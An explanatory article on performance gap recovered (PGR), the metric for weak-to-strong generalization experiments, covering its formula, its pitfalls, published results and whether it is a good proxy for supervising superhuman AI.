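# Performance gap recovered (PGR): how weak-to-strong generalization is measured

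## What PGR measures and how it is calculated

AI safety researchers use performance gap recovered (PGR) to score experiments in which a less capable AI model supplies the training labels for a more capable one. The gap is the difference between the weaker model's own test score and the score the stronger model reaches when it trains on correct answers. PGR is the fraction of that gap the stronger model closes when it trains only on the weaker model's labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, defined the measure. Later work has largely adopted it, and in 2026 Anthropic had AI agents try to maximize it.

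PGR grew out of a worry that people may be unable to reliably supervise models much more capable than they are. Developers steer today's chatbots largely through human judgement. People compare a model's answers, and further training favours the kind they preferred. This works only while the judges can tell good work from bad. *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI's announcement accompanying the paper, gives the example of a model that writes millions of lines of novel and possibly dangerous code, which even experts would struggle to understand. People would then be weak supervisors, approving some bad work and rejecting some good work, with no known correct answers to check their judgements against. OpenAI uses the term "superalignment" for the problem of aligning systems much more capable than the people supervising them.

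Burns and colleagues could not study superhuman systems directly, so they used a small model to stand in for the human supervisor and a large model for the superhuman system. The analogy is imperfect, but the researcher knows the right answers and can therefore measure how much the flawed supervision reduces performance. The large model might learn to imitate its supervisor, including its mistakes. Or it might already be able to do the task from its pretraining (the long first phase of training, on general data), so that even faulty labels could be enough to show it which task to do. Burns and colleagues called it weak-to-strong generalization when the large model outperforms the supervisor that labelled its data.

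### The three training runs

Researchers first create the weak supervisor by finetuning a small pretrained model (training it further on one task) with ground-truth labels, the answers that the dataset treats as correct. The supervisor's test score is the weak performance. The supervisor then labels new examples, and its predictions, including the wrong ones, become the weak labels.

Next, the researchers finetune a large pretrained model, the strong student, on those weak labels. They also finetune another copy of the large model on ground-truth labels, and its test score is the strong ceiling. Burns and colleagues meant the ceiling to represent "everything the strong model knows" about the task, but in practice it is just the score from one round of training.

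The supervisor must not label examples it was trained on, because a model can nearly memorise its training data, and its labels there would be far more accurate than its labels on new examples. For their language tasks, Burns and colleagues therefore split each dataset in half, trained the supervisor on the first half and used it to label the second. They kept related items, such as those built on the same question, in the same half so that near-duplicates would not appear in both. These labels were soft, meaning that the supervisor gave a probability for each class (70% yes, for example) rather than a single answer. They then evaluated all three models on the same test set, which has ground-truth answers.

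Ground truth can still leak into the student's training through the choice of when to stop. A student's accuracy often rises, then falls as it begins to fit its supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that stopping language-task students when their accuracy on the true answers peaked added about 10 percentage points of PGR compared with using the weak labels to decide when to stop. They described this as cheating, since a real weak supervisor would not have the true answers. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models, used a separate set of weakly labelled data to decide when to stop.

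### The formula, with an example

Three test scores go into the calculation:

PGR = (student score − weak score) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak score)

The top line is the student's gain over its supervisor. The bottom line is the gap, the largest gain one would normally expect.

Burns and colleagues give an example from image recognition. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which correctly classified 56.6% of test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The students were built on two stronger networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/8, both pretrained on unlabelled images with a method called DINO. The researchers froze both networks and trained only a linear classifier on top of each, using 40,000 images, then tested it on 10,000.

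Trained on AlexNet's labels, the ResNet-50 student reached 60.7%, against a ceiling of 63.7%. It gained 4.1 of a possible 7.1 points over AlexNet, a PGR of about 58%. The ViT-B/8 student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, gaining 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, a PGR of about 42%.

So the student with the lower PGR is the better classifier. It is 3.5 points more accurate than the other, and it improved on AlexNet by nearly twice as much. Its PGR is lower because it fell 10.7 points short of its ceiling, while the ResNet-50 student fell 3.0 points short. PGR measures how fully the weak labels elicited a given model's capability, so accuracy is the better guide for choosing between the two models.

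### Scores of 0 and 1, and scores outside that range

A PGR of 1 means that the student performed as well after training on weak labels as it would have after training on true ones, and a PGR of 0 means that it performed no better than its supervisor. A student that imitates its supervisor perfectly scores exactly 0, and Burns and colleagues expected naive finetuning (training on the weak labels with no correction for their errors) to produce this result if the data were unlimited. But a score of 0 doesn't establish imitation, because a student could make as many mistakes as its supervisor on entirely different examples. Testing for imitation requires counting directly how often the two models agree.

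A negative score means that the student did worse than its supervisor. A score above 1, or 100%, means that it beat the ceiling, which is possible because the ceiling is a trained model's result and not a mathematical limit. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) reported several such scores in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* Their floor was a small chat model with no finetuning on the task, and their ceiling was a large model finetuned on the dataset's correct solutions. The small model answered every question ten times, and the large model trained only on questions where the answers mostly agreed. The newly trained model then answered the discarded questions, and the researchers added its more consistent answers to the training set for a final round. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, a Llama 3 student reached 81.5% against a ceiling of 80.36%, for a PGR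 of 120.5%. Its training data differed from the ceiling's and came partly from the strong model itself, so the ceiling was not guaranteed to score higher. With the same method, when the researchers kept only questions on which all ten answers agreed, a Llama 3 student on the harder MATH problems did worse than its supervisor, for a PGR of −12.8%.

*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses the same ratio with a different floor and ceiling, and calls it Reasoning Gap Recovered. The floor is the score of a small model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and the ceiling is the student model's score after its own reinforcement learning. One result was 187.5%. A result above 100% means the student did better by imitating a weak reasoner's written-out steps than through reinforcement learning, which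 is expensive. It doesn't show how the student would have done with correct solutions to copy, so these percentages aren't directly comparable with those of Shi and colleagues.

The ratio stops working when the supervisor matches or beats the ceiling. If the two scores are equal, the formula divides by zero. If the supervisor scores higher, the denominator is negative and better students get lower scores. This happened in Yuan and colleagues' results on AMC, a mathematics competition, where the supervisor scored 65.0% and the ceiling 60.0%. A student at 57.5% received a PGR of 150% and a better one at 62.5% received 50%, though both did worse than their supervisor.

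Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, handled the problem better. Their floor is the weak model finetuned on ground truth, and their ceiling is the strong model finetuned on the true answers to the same questions that the weak model labels. With Mistral-7B supervising Llama3-8B, the supervisor scored higher than the ceiling on two of four datasets, by 89.4% to 89.1% on HellaSwag (commonsense inference) and by 89.4% to 86.5% on ETHICS (moral judgements). They called PGR invalid in those cases and left the cells blank. On ETHICS, the naive student's accuracy had dropped to 66.9%, yet the formula would have given it a PGR of nearly 8.

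| Case | Weak score (%) | Ceiling (%) | Student (%) | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, Llama 3, GSM8K | 74.8 | 80.36 | 81.5 | 1.21 |
| Shi and colleagues, DeepSeek, MATH | 11.4 | 19.6 | 21.8 | 1.27 |
| Guo and Yang, Mistral to Llama 3, GSM8K | 11.6 | 12.6 | 9.2 | −2.43 |
| Guo and Yang, Mistral to Llama 3, ETHICS | 89.4 | 86.5 | 66.9 | left blank |
| Yuan and colleagues, AMC, first student | 65.0 | 60.0 | 57.5 | 1.50 |
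| Yuan and colleagues, AMC, second student | 65.0 | 60.0 | 62.5 | 0.50 |

A gap that isn't negative can still be too small to use. EleutherAI dropped four datasets because the supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999 out of 1, leaving almost nothing to recover.

### How the size of the gap affects the score

Suppose a student scores 80% and its ceiling is 90%. If its supervisor scores 60%, PGR is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67. If its supervisor scores 75%, PGR is 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33. A better supervisor can therefore lower PGR even when the student's accuracy and ceiling stay the same, which makes PGR hard to compare across supervisors. Yang, Ma and Liu (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, reported PGR for several weak models and remarked that the variations between them "do not provide meaningful insights".

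A small gap also magnifies measurement error. Again with invented numbers, a one-point error in the student's measured accuracy changes PGR by 0.05 if the gap is 20 points and by 0.25 if it is 4 points. Overstating the ceiling by one point lowers PGR by roughly PGR ÷ gap, and overstating the floor by one point lowers it by roughly (1 − PGR) ÷ gap.

Published results show the same magnification of error. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, reported one student's accuracy as 0.775 ± 0.009 and its PGR as 0.421 ± 0.042. The error is nearly five times larger in PGR, as expected with a gap of about 21 points. Shi and colleagues had a smaller gap. Their DeepSeek models were 8.2 points, or 41 problems, apart on a 500-problem MATH test, so each extra correct answer added 2.4 percentage points to PGR. At an accuracy near 20%, sampling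 error alone is about 1.8 points on a test of that size, or about 0.22 of PGR even if the floor and ceiling were known exactly.

Shi and colleagues checked this by running the same models on a much larger MATH test. One student's PGR fell from 119.5% to 98.5%, just below the ceiling. Several others stayed above 100%, the best at 111%, and Shi and colleagues concluded that the 500-problem test was representative enough. But with a gap this narrow, a single score of 120% on 500 problems is weak evidence that a student has exceeded its ceiling.

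Average PGR across several tasks also depends on how it is calculated. Suppose a student gains 16 points of a 20-point gap on one task, a PGR of 0.8, and loses 1 point on another where the gap is 2, a PGR of −0.5. The mean of the two ratios is 0.15, but pooling the points first gives 15 out of 22, or 0.68. The mean is lower because it weights both tasks equally, so a one-point loss on a task with almost no gap cancels most of a large gain elsewhere. Burns and colleagues took the median across their language tasks, which reduces the effect of a few extreme values but also hides them. Cui and colleagues had several weak models teach one student, each giving a different floor, so they computed a PGR against each floor and averaged the results. A reader comparing headline scores needs to know which of these methods produced them.

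### The same ratio in terms of error

Theoretical papers usually work with errors, where lower is better. If accuracy is 1 minus the error rate, substituting into the formula turns it into:

PGR = (weak error − student error) ÷ (weak error − ceiling error)

Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, write PGR in terms of excess risk, which in their setting is the average squared distance between a model's predictions and the true function, excluding random noise in the labels. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, use half that average. The factor of one half cancels in the PGR ratio, as does any constant subtracted from all three errors. Switching to a different kind of score can change PGR. For example, EleutherAI computed PGR from ROC AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one), and the same three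 models could have a different PGR if it were computed from accuracy.

Wu and colleagues also distinguish whether weak-to-strong generalization occurs from how much occurs, a distinction that a single number can obscure. It occurs if the student's error is lower than the supervisor's, and PGR then measures how much of the possible improvement the student achieved.

The error form can be used to predict PGR from the properties of the models. In Dong and colleagues' analysis, the supervisor's error comes mainly from noise in the few true labels it was trained on, and is spread over all the features it uses. The student inherits the part of that error in the features both models share, and averages out the rest as it gets more weak labels. With plentiful data, the ceiling's error shrinks towards zero, so PGR approaches 1 minus the fraction of the supervisor's features that the student shares.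 The supervisor in their simulations used 200 features, so sharing 10 of them with the student implies a PGR of about 0.95, and sharing 90 implies about 0.55.

In the simulation with 90 shared features, the student beat its supervisor but did worse than a strong model trained directly on the small set of true labels used to train the supervisor. PGR doesn't include this comparison, so Dong and colleagues also report the outperforming ratio, which is the directly trained model's error divided by the student's. A ratio below 1 means the directly trained model had the lower error, so the weak supervisor was unnecessary.

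## What the original experiments recovered, and how much prompting explains

In OpenAI's 2023 experiments, PGR ranged from about zero to nearly 80%, depending on the task, the sizes of the two models and the training method. Burns and colleagues took all their language models from one series with the same general architecture and pretraining data as GPT-4. These were base models, which are pretrained but not further trained to follow instructions. The largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor in the paper is a small model from this series, not GPT-2 itself.

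### Results with naive finetuning

The researchers used 22 standard language datasets on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment. They turned each into a yes-or-no task with equal numbers of yes and no answers, so guessing scores 50%. A multiple-choice question, for example, became several question-and-answer pairs, and the model had to judge whether each answer was correct.

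In the chess task, the model read the moves of a game up to a puzzle position and had to write the best next move. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles, then labelled another 50,000 with the move it gave the highest probability.

The last task was reward modelling. A reward model predicts which of two chatbot answers a person will prefer, and developers then train the chatbot to score well on those predictions. Burns and colleagues used OpenAI's comparison data for ChatGPT and measured only how accurately the models predicted people's choices, without going on to train a chatbot.

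Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every pairing, but the amount recovered varied widely. On the language tasks, median PGR was above 20% even when the supervisor was tiny and the student had many orders of magnitude more compute. PGR rose with the size of either model and was often above 50% for the largest students. On chess, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and above 40% when the two models were close in size. For a given supervisor, chess PGR fell as the student grew. On reward modelling, PGR was about 10% and almost never above 20%, even when the models were fairly close in size.

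The chess trend is discouraging for superalignment, where the gap between supervisor and student would be large. The language trend is the opposite, so these experiments don't support a general rule about how PGR changes as models grow. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against the true answers many times during development, which can make results look better than they are. To limit this, they kept GPT-4 and about half the language datasets out of those checks.

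### The auxiliary confidence loss

Naive finetuning penalises the student whenever it disagrees with a weak label, even if the label is wrong. The auxiliary confidence loss reduces that penalty by also rewarding the student for being confident in its own prediction:

L = (1 − α) × CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α × CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

CE is cross-entropy, a penalty for predicted probabilities that are far from a target. For an example x, f(x) is the student's probability that the answer is yes, and f_w(x) is the supervisor's. The term f̂_t(x) is the student's prediction rounded to 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t, and to 0 otherwise. The weight α determines how much this rounded prediction counts.

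Training begins with α at 0, so the student learns only from the weak labels. Over the first fifth of training, α rises steadily to 0.5, or to 0.75 for the largest students. Suppose α is 0.75, the supervisor gives an example a 30% chance of being a yes, and the student's prediction rounds to yes. The combined target is then 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student trains towards yes even though the weak label was closer to no.

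The researchers set the threshold so that exactly half of each batch rounds to yes. This adds some outside information, because it relies on their having balanced the datasets. Setting the threshold this way made little difference for most pairs of models but helped significantly in a few settings, and it is practical only when there are few possible answers.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than naive finetuning for smaller students, and on some datasets it had little effect or lowered accuracy. It also made the stopping point matter less. For pairs with a large gap between supervisor and student, using the true answers instead of the weak labels to decide when to stop training added about 15 percentage points of PGR with naive finetuning, but only about 5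 with the confidence loss. This fits the intended explanation that the loss keeps the student from learning its supervisor's mistakes.

But at an α of 0.75, three quarters of the training target comes from the strong student's own predictions. The weak labels guide the student early on, and after that it learns mostly from those predictions, so the 80% is probably not all due to the supervisor.

### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

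On chess, PGR was high across small gaps and low across large ones, so Burns and colleagues tried replacing one large step with several small ones. The smallest model labeled puzzles for a somewhat larger model, which trained on them and then labeled a new set for the next size up, and so on until the largest model had trained. They used two intermediate models, which made three rounds of training, each with 50,000 new puzzles.

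Bootstrapping raised PGR on the chess puzzles, especially for the largest students. With naive finetuning, a student's accuracy levelled off as the gap widened, while with bootstrapping it kept rising. It gave only small gains on the language tasks and none on reward modelling. Burns and colleagues had some reason to expect this, since PGR on those tasks didn't fall as the gap widened, which left little for smaller steps to improve.

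### Generative finetuning and the reward-model figure

For reward modelling, the researchers gave the student an extra round of training before it saw any weak labels. It learned to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations and their candidate answers, including those people had ranked worst, with no information about which answers people preferred. The researchers wanted to make the relevant concepts more prominent in the model, so that weak labels could elicit them more easily.

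The extra training also improves a model that then trains on the true preferences, so the old ceiling would have been too low. In a made-up example, the supervisor scores 60%, the student 66% and the old ceiling 70%, which gives a PGR of 60%. If the extra training raises the ceiling to 72%, PGR falls to 50%. Burns and colleagues used the higher ceiling and still found that PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. But some of the candidate answers came from people or stronger models, so the text may have helped the student in ways its supervisor could not.

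The paper's best reward-modelling figure, a PGR of 30–40%, also depends on stopping each student when its accuracy on the true preferences peaked. A real supervisor could not do this, because it would not have the true preferences. When the gap between the models was large, the peak often came before the student finished its first pass through the training data. Picking the best of many noisy test scores also overstates accuracy slightly. Burns and colleagues presented the figure as a sign of what better stopping rules might achieve. Adding the gain from generative finetuning to the naive 10% suggests that a real supervisor could expect a PGR closer to 20–30%.

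### Results on openly available models

OpenAI's models and reward data were private, but other groups have found the basic effect with public ones. EleutherAI used Qwen1.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, to supervise Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion. PGR was above zero on all 21 datasets with a measurable gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling, which was Llama 3 8B finetuned on the true labels. EleutherAI's standard training already included the confidence loss, so its main result isn't a test of naive finetuning alone.

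The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets. The average gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.135), so this is weak evidence that the loss helps on a typical dataset. The result is consistent with OpenAI's 2023 experiments, where the large gains came from much wider gaps between the weak and strong models, and the loss had little effect on models of about this size.

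EleutherAI also had the student relabel its own training data and then trained a fresh copy on the new labels. In other runs, EleutherAI dropped the 10% of examples where the weak label differed most from the output of a simple classifier built on the student's internal activations. Neither change helped consistently. EleutherAI suggested that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already elicit nearly all of the strong model's knowledge about these tasks.

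Later results suggest that was too pessimistic about better methods. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) used GPT-2 and Qwen-1.8B to supervise Qwen-14B, and took Qwen-14B finetuned on true labels as the ceiling. Its method trains a classifier to predict whether Qwen-14B can answer a question correctly. If the classifier's score is high enough, Qwen-14B's own answer replaces the weak label. Otherwise, the method adjusts the weak label towards the labels of similar questions.

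| Supervisor and method | SciQ (science) | BoolQ (reading) | CosmosQA (commonsense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, naive | 46.0% | 3.9% | 21.4% |
| GPT-2, confidence loss | 61.0% | −10.8% | 27.5% |
| GPT-2, selective | 64.8% | 14.9% | 35.2% |
| Qwen-1.8B, naive | 44.8% | 17.6% | 21.2% |
| Qwen-1.8B, confidence loss | 59.4% | 32.9% | 20.9% |
| Qwen-1.8B, selective | 70.8% | 40.7% | 44.6% |

The selective method had the highest PGR in every column, while the confidence loss left one student worse than its supervisor. The weak labels explain only part of the selective method's improvement, because its classifier had learned from true answers on another dataset and the strong model had produced many of the training labels itself. When Lang and colleagues removed the classifier, PGR on CosmosQA with the Qwen-1.8B supervisor fell from 44.6% to 21.1%, about the same as naive finetuning.

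The math experiments by Shi and colleagues show that choosing better weak labels can by itself recover nearly all of the performance gap. With Llama 3 8B Instruct supervising Llama 3 70B on GSM8K, naive finetuning gave a PGR of 7.2%. Keeping only the small model's more consistent answers raised PGR to 98.6%, before any of the student's own answers were added to the training data.

### What the strong model can do without weak labels

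PGR doesn't account for how well the strong model would have done without weak labels. Suppose a supervisor scores 60%, its student 80% and the ceiling 90%. PGR is 67% whether the strong model scores 50% with no training on the task, in which case the weak labels added 30 points, or 78%, in which case they added only two.

Burns and colleagues ran this comparison on seven of the language tasks. They gave the models a short instruction, either alone (zero-shot) or with five correctly labelled examples (five-shot). Both prompts worked poorly for most model sizes and much better for the largest. On many tasks, the largest models performed about as well with five-shot prompting as with finetuning on the full set of true labels, the method they used to set the ceiling.

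The original experiments also tested prompts containing five examples with weak labels. These worked less well than prompts with correct labels. For the largest students, though, they matched or beat naive finetuning on thousands of weak labels. Finetuning with the confidence loss generally still did better than these prompts.

The models in the chess experiments had seen many chess games in pretraining and could solve some puzzles zero-shot. After finetuning on labels from much weaker supervisors, some strong students were less accurate than the same model with no finetuning. PGR can still be positive in such a case, as long as the student is more accurate than its supervisor.

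Critics in online forums doubted the main results because of these baselines. One argued that if a few examples in a prompt can get most of the PGR, the strong model hardly needs finetuning, and the weak labels only bring out what it already knows. Another suggested that telling a highly capable, instruction-following model what people want might work better than training it on labels known to be unreliable.

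Burns and colleagues would accept part of this, since they aimed to elicit existing knowledge. They also acknowledged that the language tasks may have appeared in pretraining, for instance as questions on web forums, which would make that knowledge unusually easy to elicit. They conjectured that this exposure helps prompting more than finetuning. If so, prompting would lose more of its advantage on new, superhuman tasks, and the baseline would be a poor predictor of performance on them. They left testing this conjecture to future work.

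The original image experiment is some evidence against the strongest form of the objection. The DINO networks had seen no class labels in pretraining, and nobody could prompt them. A new classifier on top of such a network can only guess until it is trained, so the students got all their information about the classes from AlexNet's labels.

Prompting can also underestimate a model's abilities. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, found that Llama 3 base models often did no better than chance zero-shot, even with a carefully optimised prompt. The researchers then got much better performance from the same models without any outside labels. Their algorithm starts by randomly labelling a few examples, typically eight. It picks another example, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the existing ones, and fixes any contradictions, such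 as two different answers to one question both being marked true. It keeps the new label if the whole set becomes more predictable and consistent, and sometimes even if it doesn't, so that the search doesn't get stuck. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

A method with no supervisor matched training on true labels at judging the truth of answers (TruthfulQA) and the correctness of math solutions (GSM8K). Its PGR would be about 1 with any weaker supervisor as the baseline. This supports the critics better than the prompting results do, because the method also works without the five correct examples used in the prompts.

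The method fails when the model can't guess which concept people have in mind. Wen and colleagues tested this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and their algorithm did no better than chance. Labels from even an unreliable judge with that preference would have contained information about it. Weak labels therefore matter most when the task isn't obvious from its description, and a high PGR on familiar questions about science or sentiment is poor evidence of how well a method would do on such tasks.

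*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that much of a student's advantage comes from pretraining. The study used 154 snapshots of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B from different points in pretraining. Each snapshot learned from a smaller model's labels to predict which answers were more helpful or harmless. Early snapshots did worse than their supervisors, but later ones overtook them, and accuracy then levelled off with further pretraining.

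Yao and colleagues also found that students did better when a linear classifier could read the relevant concept more accurately from the snapshot's activations. For Pythia on the harmlessness task, this accuracy explained about 90% of the variation in student performance. But the students were themselves linear classifiers on top of frozen snapshots, so a close relationship was likely. The experiment shows that weak labels weren't enough without pretraining, but it doesn't show how much pretraining alone would have achieved.

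### When some correct labels are available

Someone with a few correct labels could use them to train a weak supervisor or to train the strong model directly. The outperforming ratio from Dong and colleagues compares these two options, and a ratio below 1 means direct training is better.

PGR can be high when this ratio is low. In their simulations, the supervisor uses 200 features and the strong model 100. Let n be the number of correct labels and k the number of features the models share, and suppose the student gets 10,000 weak labels. If noise in the correct labels causes all the error, their formulas give the following, in multiples of the noise variance:

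- Supervisor: 200 ÷ (n − 201)
- Student: [k + 0.01 × (200 − k)] ÷ (n − 201)
- Directly trained strong model: 100 ÷ (n − 101)

The ceiling's error is about 0.01 throughout.

| Correct labels | Shared features | Supervisor error | Student error | Direct training error | PGR | Outperforming ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 10 | 1.01 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 5.6 |
| 400 | 90 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
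| 210 | 10 | 22.2 | 1.32 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

With 10 shared features, PGR is almost the same for 400 correct labels as for 210. Compared with direct training, training the student on the supervisor's labels cuts the error by more than four fifths with 400 correct labels but raises it by about 44% with 210. The supervisor is so poor with 210 that the student can close 94% of the gap and still have a larger error than direct training would give.

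The original language experiments would also do badly on this test. Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half, so a strong model trained on the supervisor's half should score about as well as the ceiling. The outperforming ratio would then be below 1 whenever PGR was. They used true labels only to create a supervisor that could stand in for fallible people, so this isn't a flaw in their design. Direct training wouldn't be an option on a task that nobody can label correctly. The outperforming ratio is more useful than PGR for anyone who has correct labels and wants the most accurate model.

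## Whether PGR is a good proxy for supervising superhuman AI

Burns and colleagues hoped that weak supervisors could one day draw out a superhuman model's own judgement about whether an answer is honest or a piece of code is safe. Developers could then use that judgement as a reward model or safety classifier when training superhuman systems. A high PGR today is progress towards that goal only if four things are true:

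1. A small model's errors resemble the errors people will make as supervisors.
2. The strong model already knows the task, and the strong ceiling shows what it knows.
3. Average test accuracy tracks the behaviour that matters for safety.
4. Methods that raise PGR today will keep working on stronger models.

Burns and colleagues didn't claim to have established all four. In most earlier experiments, people supervised models less capable than themselves, and the OpenAI setup removes that one major difference from the superhuman case. Burns and colleagues said it was not a final test and listed several of the remaining differences.

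### Whether a small model's errors resemble human errors

A model pretrained on human writing has had a lot of practice predicting what people say. If people then train it on their own flawed judgements, it may learn to predict those judgements instead of giving its own better answer. A model that imitates its supervisor perfectly has a PGR of 0. The models in OpenAI's experiments had no comparable practice predicting a GPT-2-level classifier, so they were probably less prone to imitation than a superhuman model would be, and their PGR may overestimate what a superhuman model would recover under human supervision.

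The students did imitate their supervisors to some extent. If a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and its student gives the same answer on 80%, at least 10 points of that agreement must come from questions the supervisor got wrong. The student has therefore repeated at least a third of the supervisor's mistakes. With naive finetuning, Burns and colleagues often found agreement noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy on all three kinds of task. The confidence loss lowered agreement, mainly because students repeated fewer mistakes.

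Larger students repeated fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit the labels. Burns and colleagues suggested that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller models, at least when finetuning data is limited. That helps explain why students beat their supervisors, but it makes small models a worse stand-in for human supervisors, whose errors a future model might predict easily.

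*Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), a forum post with the same title as OpenAI's paper, argues that the trend must eventually reverse. It compares the student to an emulator for an old video game console, which has to run on a much more powerful computer than the console. A student may also need to be far stronger than its supervisor to copy it exactly, but should be able to do so with enough data and a wide enough gap. The post doesn't estimate how wide the gap must be, so the OpenAI results don't refute its argument.

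Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by making imitation trivial. They included the weak label in every prompt as someone's opinion and asked what the student thought. Mean PGR was 0.002 with naive finetuning and 0.046 with the confidence loss, against roughly 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks, though a few tasks still showed gains with the confidence loss. This is close to a worst case, because a superhuman model wouldn't normally see its supervisor's answer. But nearly all of the recovery disappeared even though the supervisors were no less accurate than before.

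Another experiment kept the supervisor's accuracy fixed and changed which examples it got wrong. The researchers flipped just enough of the true labels to match a weak model's error rate. They flipped labels at random, on the longest or shortest examples, on the examples where the ceiling model was least confident, or on those it most confidently got right. PGR varied widely between these label sets. Students quickly learned to reproduce errors tied to length, but they often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random.

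A simpler version of the experiment shows why the pattern of errors matters. The researchers took a mid-sized model's internal features for science questions, trained the supervisor on only some of them and gave the student all of them. The student could therefore reproduce the supervisor's labels exactly, and it barely outperformed the supervisor. When the labels were equally accurate but their errors were random, the student did much better than its labels. The researchers then added random noise to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features, and the student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy because it averaged out the noise but kept the systematic mistakes.

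People make random errors, but they also share blind spots that a capable model could learn. We can't tell from a PGR measured with a small model as supervisor which kind of error would dominate when people supervise. Burns and colleagues suggested checking this more directly by having third graders supervise today's strongest models and seeing whether the results look similar.

### Whether the strong model already knows the task

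The models' pretraining data probably included questions like those in the benchmarks, which Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage. A model would have no such examples of a superhuman skill to learn from. It might instead acquire the skill through reinforcement learning, or as a by-product of learning to predict other things, and the skill might then be harder to elicit with weak labels.

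"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" addresses the concern that students may have seen the tested abilities during pretraining with an ImageNet experiment, in which weak labels elicited an ability that the students had never seen demonstrated. But people are good at naming objects in photographs, so the experiment doesn't test whether weak labels can elicit knowledge that no person has.

Burns and colleagues also found signs of elicitation inside the language models. A linear classifier trained with true labels on the base model's activations averaged 72% accuracy across several language tasks. After the researchers finetuned the model on weak labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%, compared with 82% for full finetuning on true labels. Finetuning on weak labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the activations, although training the classifier still required true labels.

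Yao and colleagues, who ran the experiments on pretraining snapshots, also analysed a mathematical model in which success depends on this prior knowledge. The student must find one hidden direction in high-dimensional data. A strong model that starts from a random direction fails even with true labels, so the ceiling falls below the weak supervisor's performance and PGR is not meaningful. Pretraining avoids this by starting the model close to the right direction. Their worked examples guarantee success only within about 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of that direction, though in simulations starting points up to about 50 degrees away could work. They acknowledge that in other theoretical settings a student can beat its supervisor without pretraining.

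Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied how weak labels could find such a direction when training a reward model. Their strong model starts with a small subspace that contains the direction, but training still has to find the direction within it. The number of training steps needed grows roughly with s^(3/2), where s is the dimension of the subspace, and doesn't depend on the much larger dimension of the input. With 10,000 input dimensions and s = 100, s^(3/2) is only 1,000. The result explains how a limited number of weak labels could be enough, but it assumes that pretraining has already found the right subspace and that nearly all the training inputs lie in it, which may not hold on a superhuman task. Awano and Suzuki tested the theory only on synthetic data.

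A more basic limitation is that all three scores in the PGR formula require known correct answers, so nobody can calculate PGR on tasks where people can't judge the answers. Researchers can compare methods only on tasks with known answers, then hope that the best method on those is also the best on tasks people can't judge.

The forum post suggests that performance on those other tasks could level off around the best human level. If weak labels steer a model towards the closest behaviour in its pretraining data, the method can't produce behaviour much beyond what that data contains. The post acknowledges that a model's architecture might help it generalize further, but a PGR of 1 on a task people can do is no evidence that it will.

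### Estimating the gain without correct answers

Several theoretical papers estimate a student's improvement from quantities that researchers can measure without true labels. One candidate is how much the student disagrees with its supervisor. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved the following for tasks where the answer is a number:

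student error ≤ weak error − misfit

The misfit is the average squared distance between the student's predictions and the supervisor's, and both errors are also average squared distances. If the supervisor's error is 10 and the misfit is 3, the student's error is at most 7.

The proof is geometric. It treats the functions the strong model could learn as points in a region, with the supervisor outside it. Training selects the point in the region closest to the supervisor, and that point is the student. If the region is convex (it contains every weighted average of any two of its points) and includes the true function, then the lines from the student to the supervisor and from the student to the truth meet at a right angle or wider. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances, which rearranges into the inequality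 above.

Training a linear layer on a frozen network satisfies the convexity condition. The other condition, that the true function is in the region, formalizes the premise that the strong model already knows the task. If both hold, the ceiling's error is zero and PGR is at least misfit ÷ weak error. Without true labels, researchers can measure the misfit but not the weak error, so even in this ideal case they can calculate a minimum gain but not a PGR.

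Charikar and colleagues tested the idea on a dataset of molecular properties, with eight supervisors. The student with the lowest value of weak error minus misfit also had the lowest true error. But that error was 1.07, above the inequality's upper bound of 0.90, so the assumptions held only approximately. In a separate synthetic experiment, they swapped the models' roles, and the misfit then matched how much worse the student was than its supervisor. A student's disagreement with its supervisor is therefore a sign of improvement only if there is already reason to think the student is the better model.

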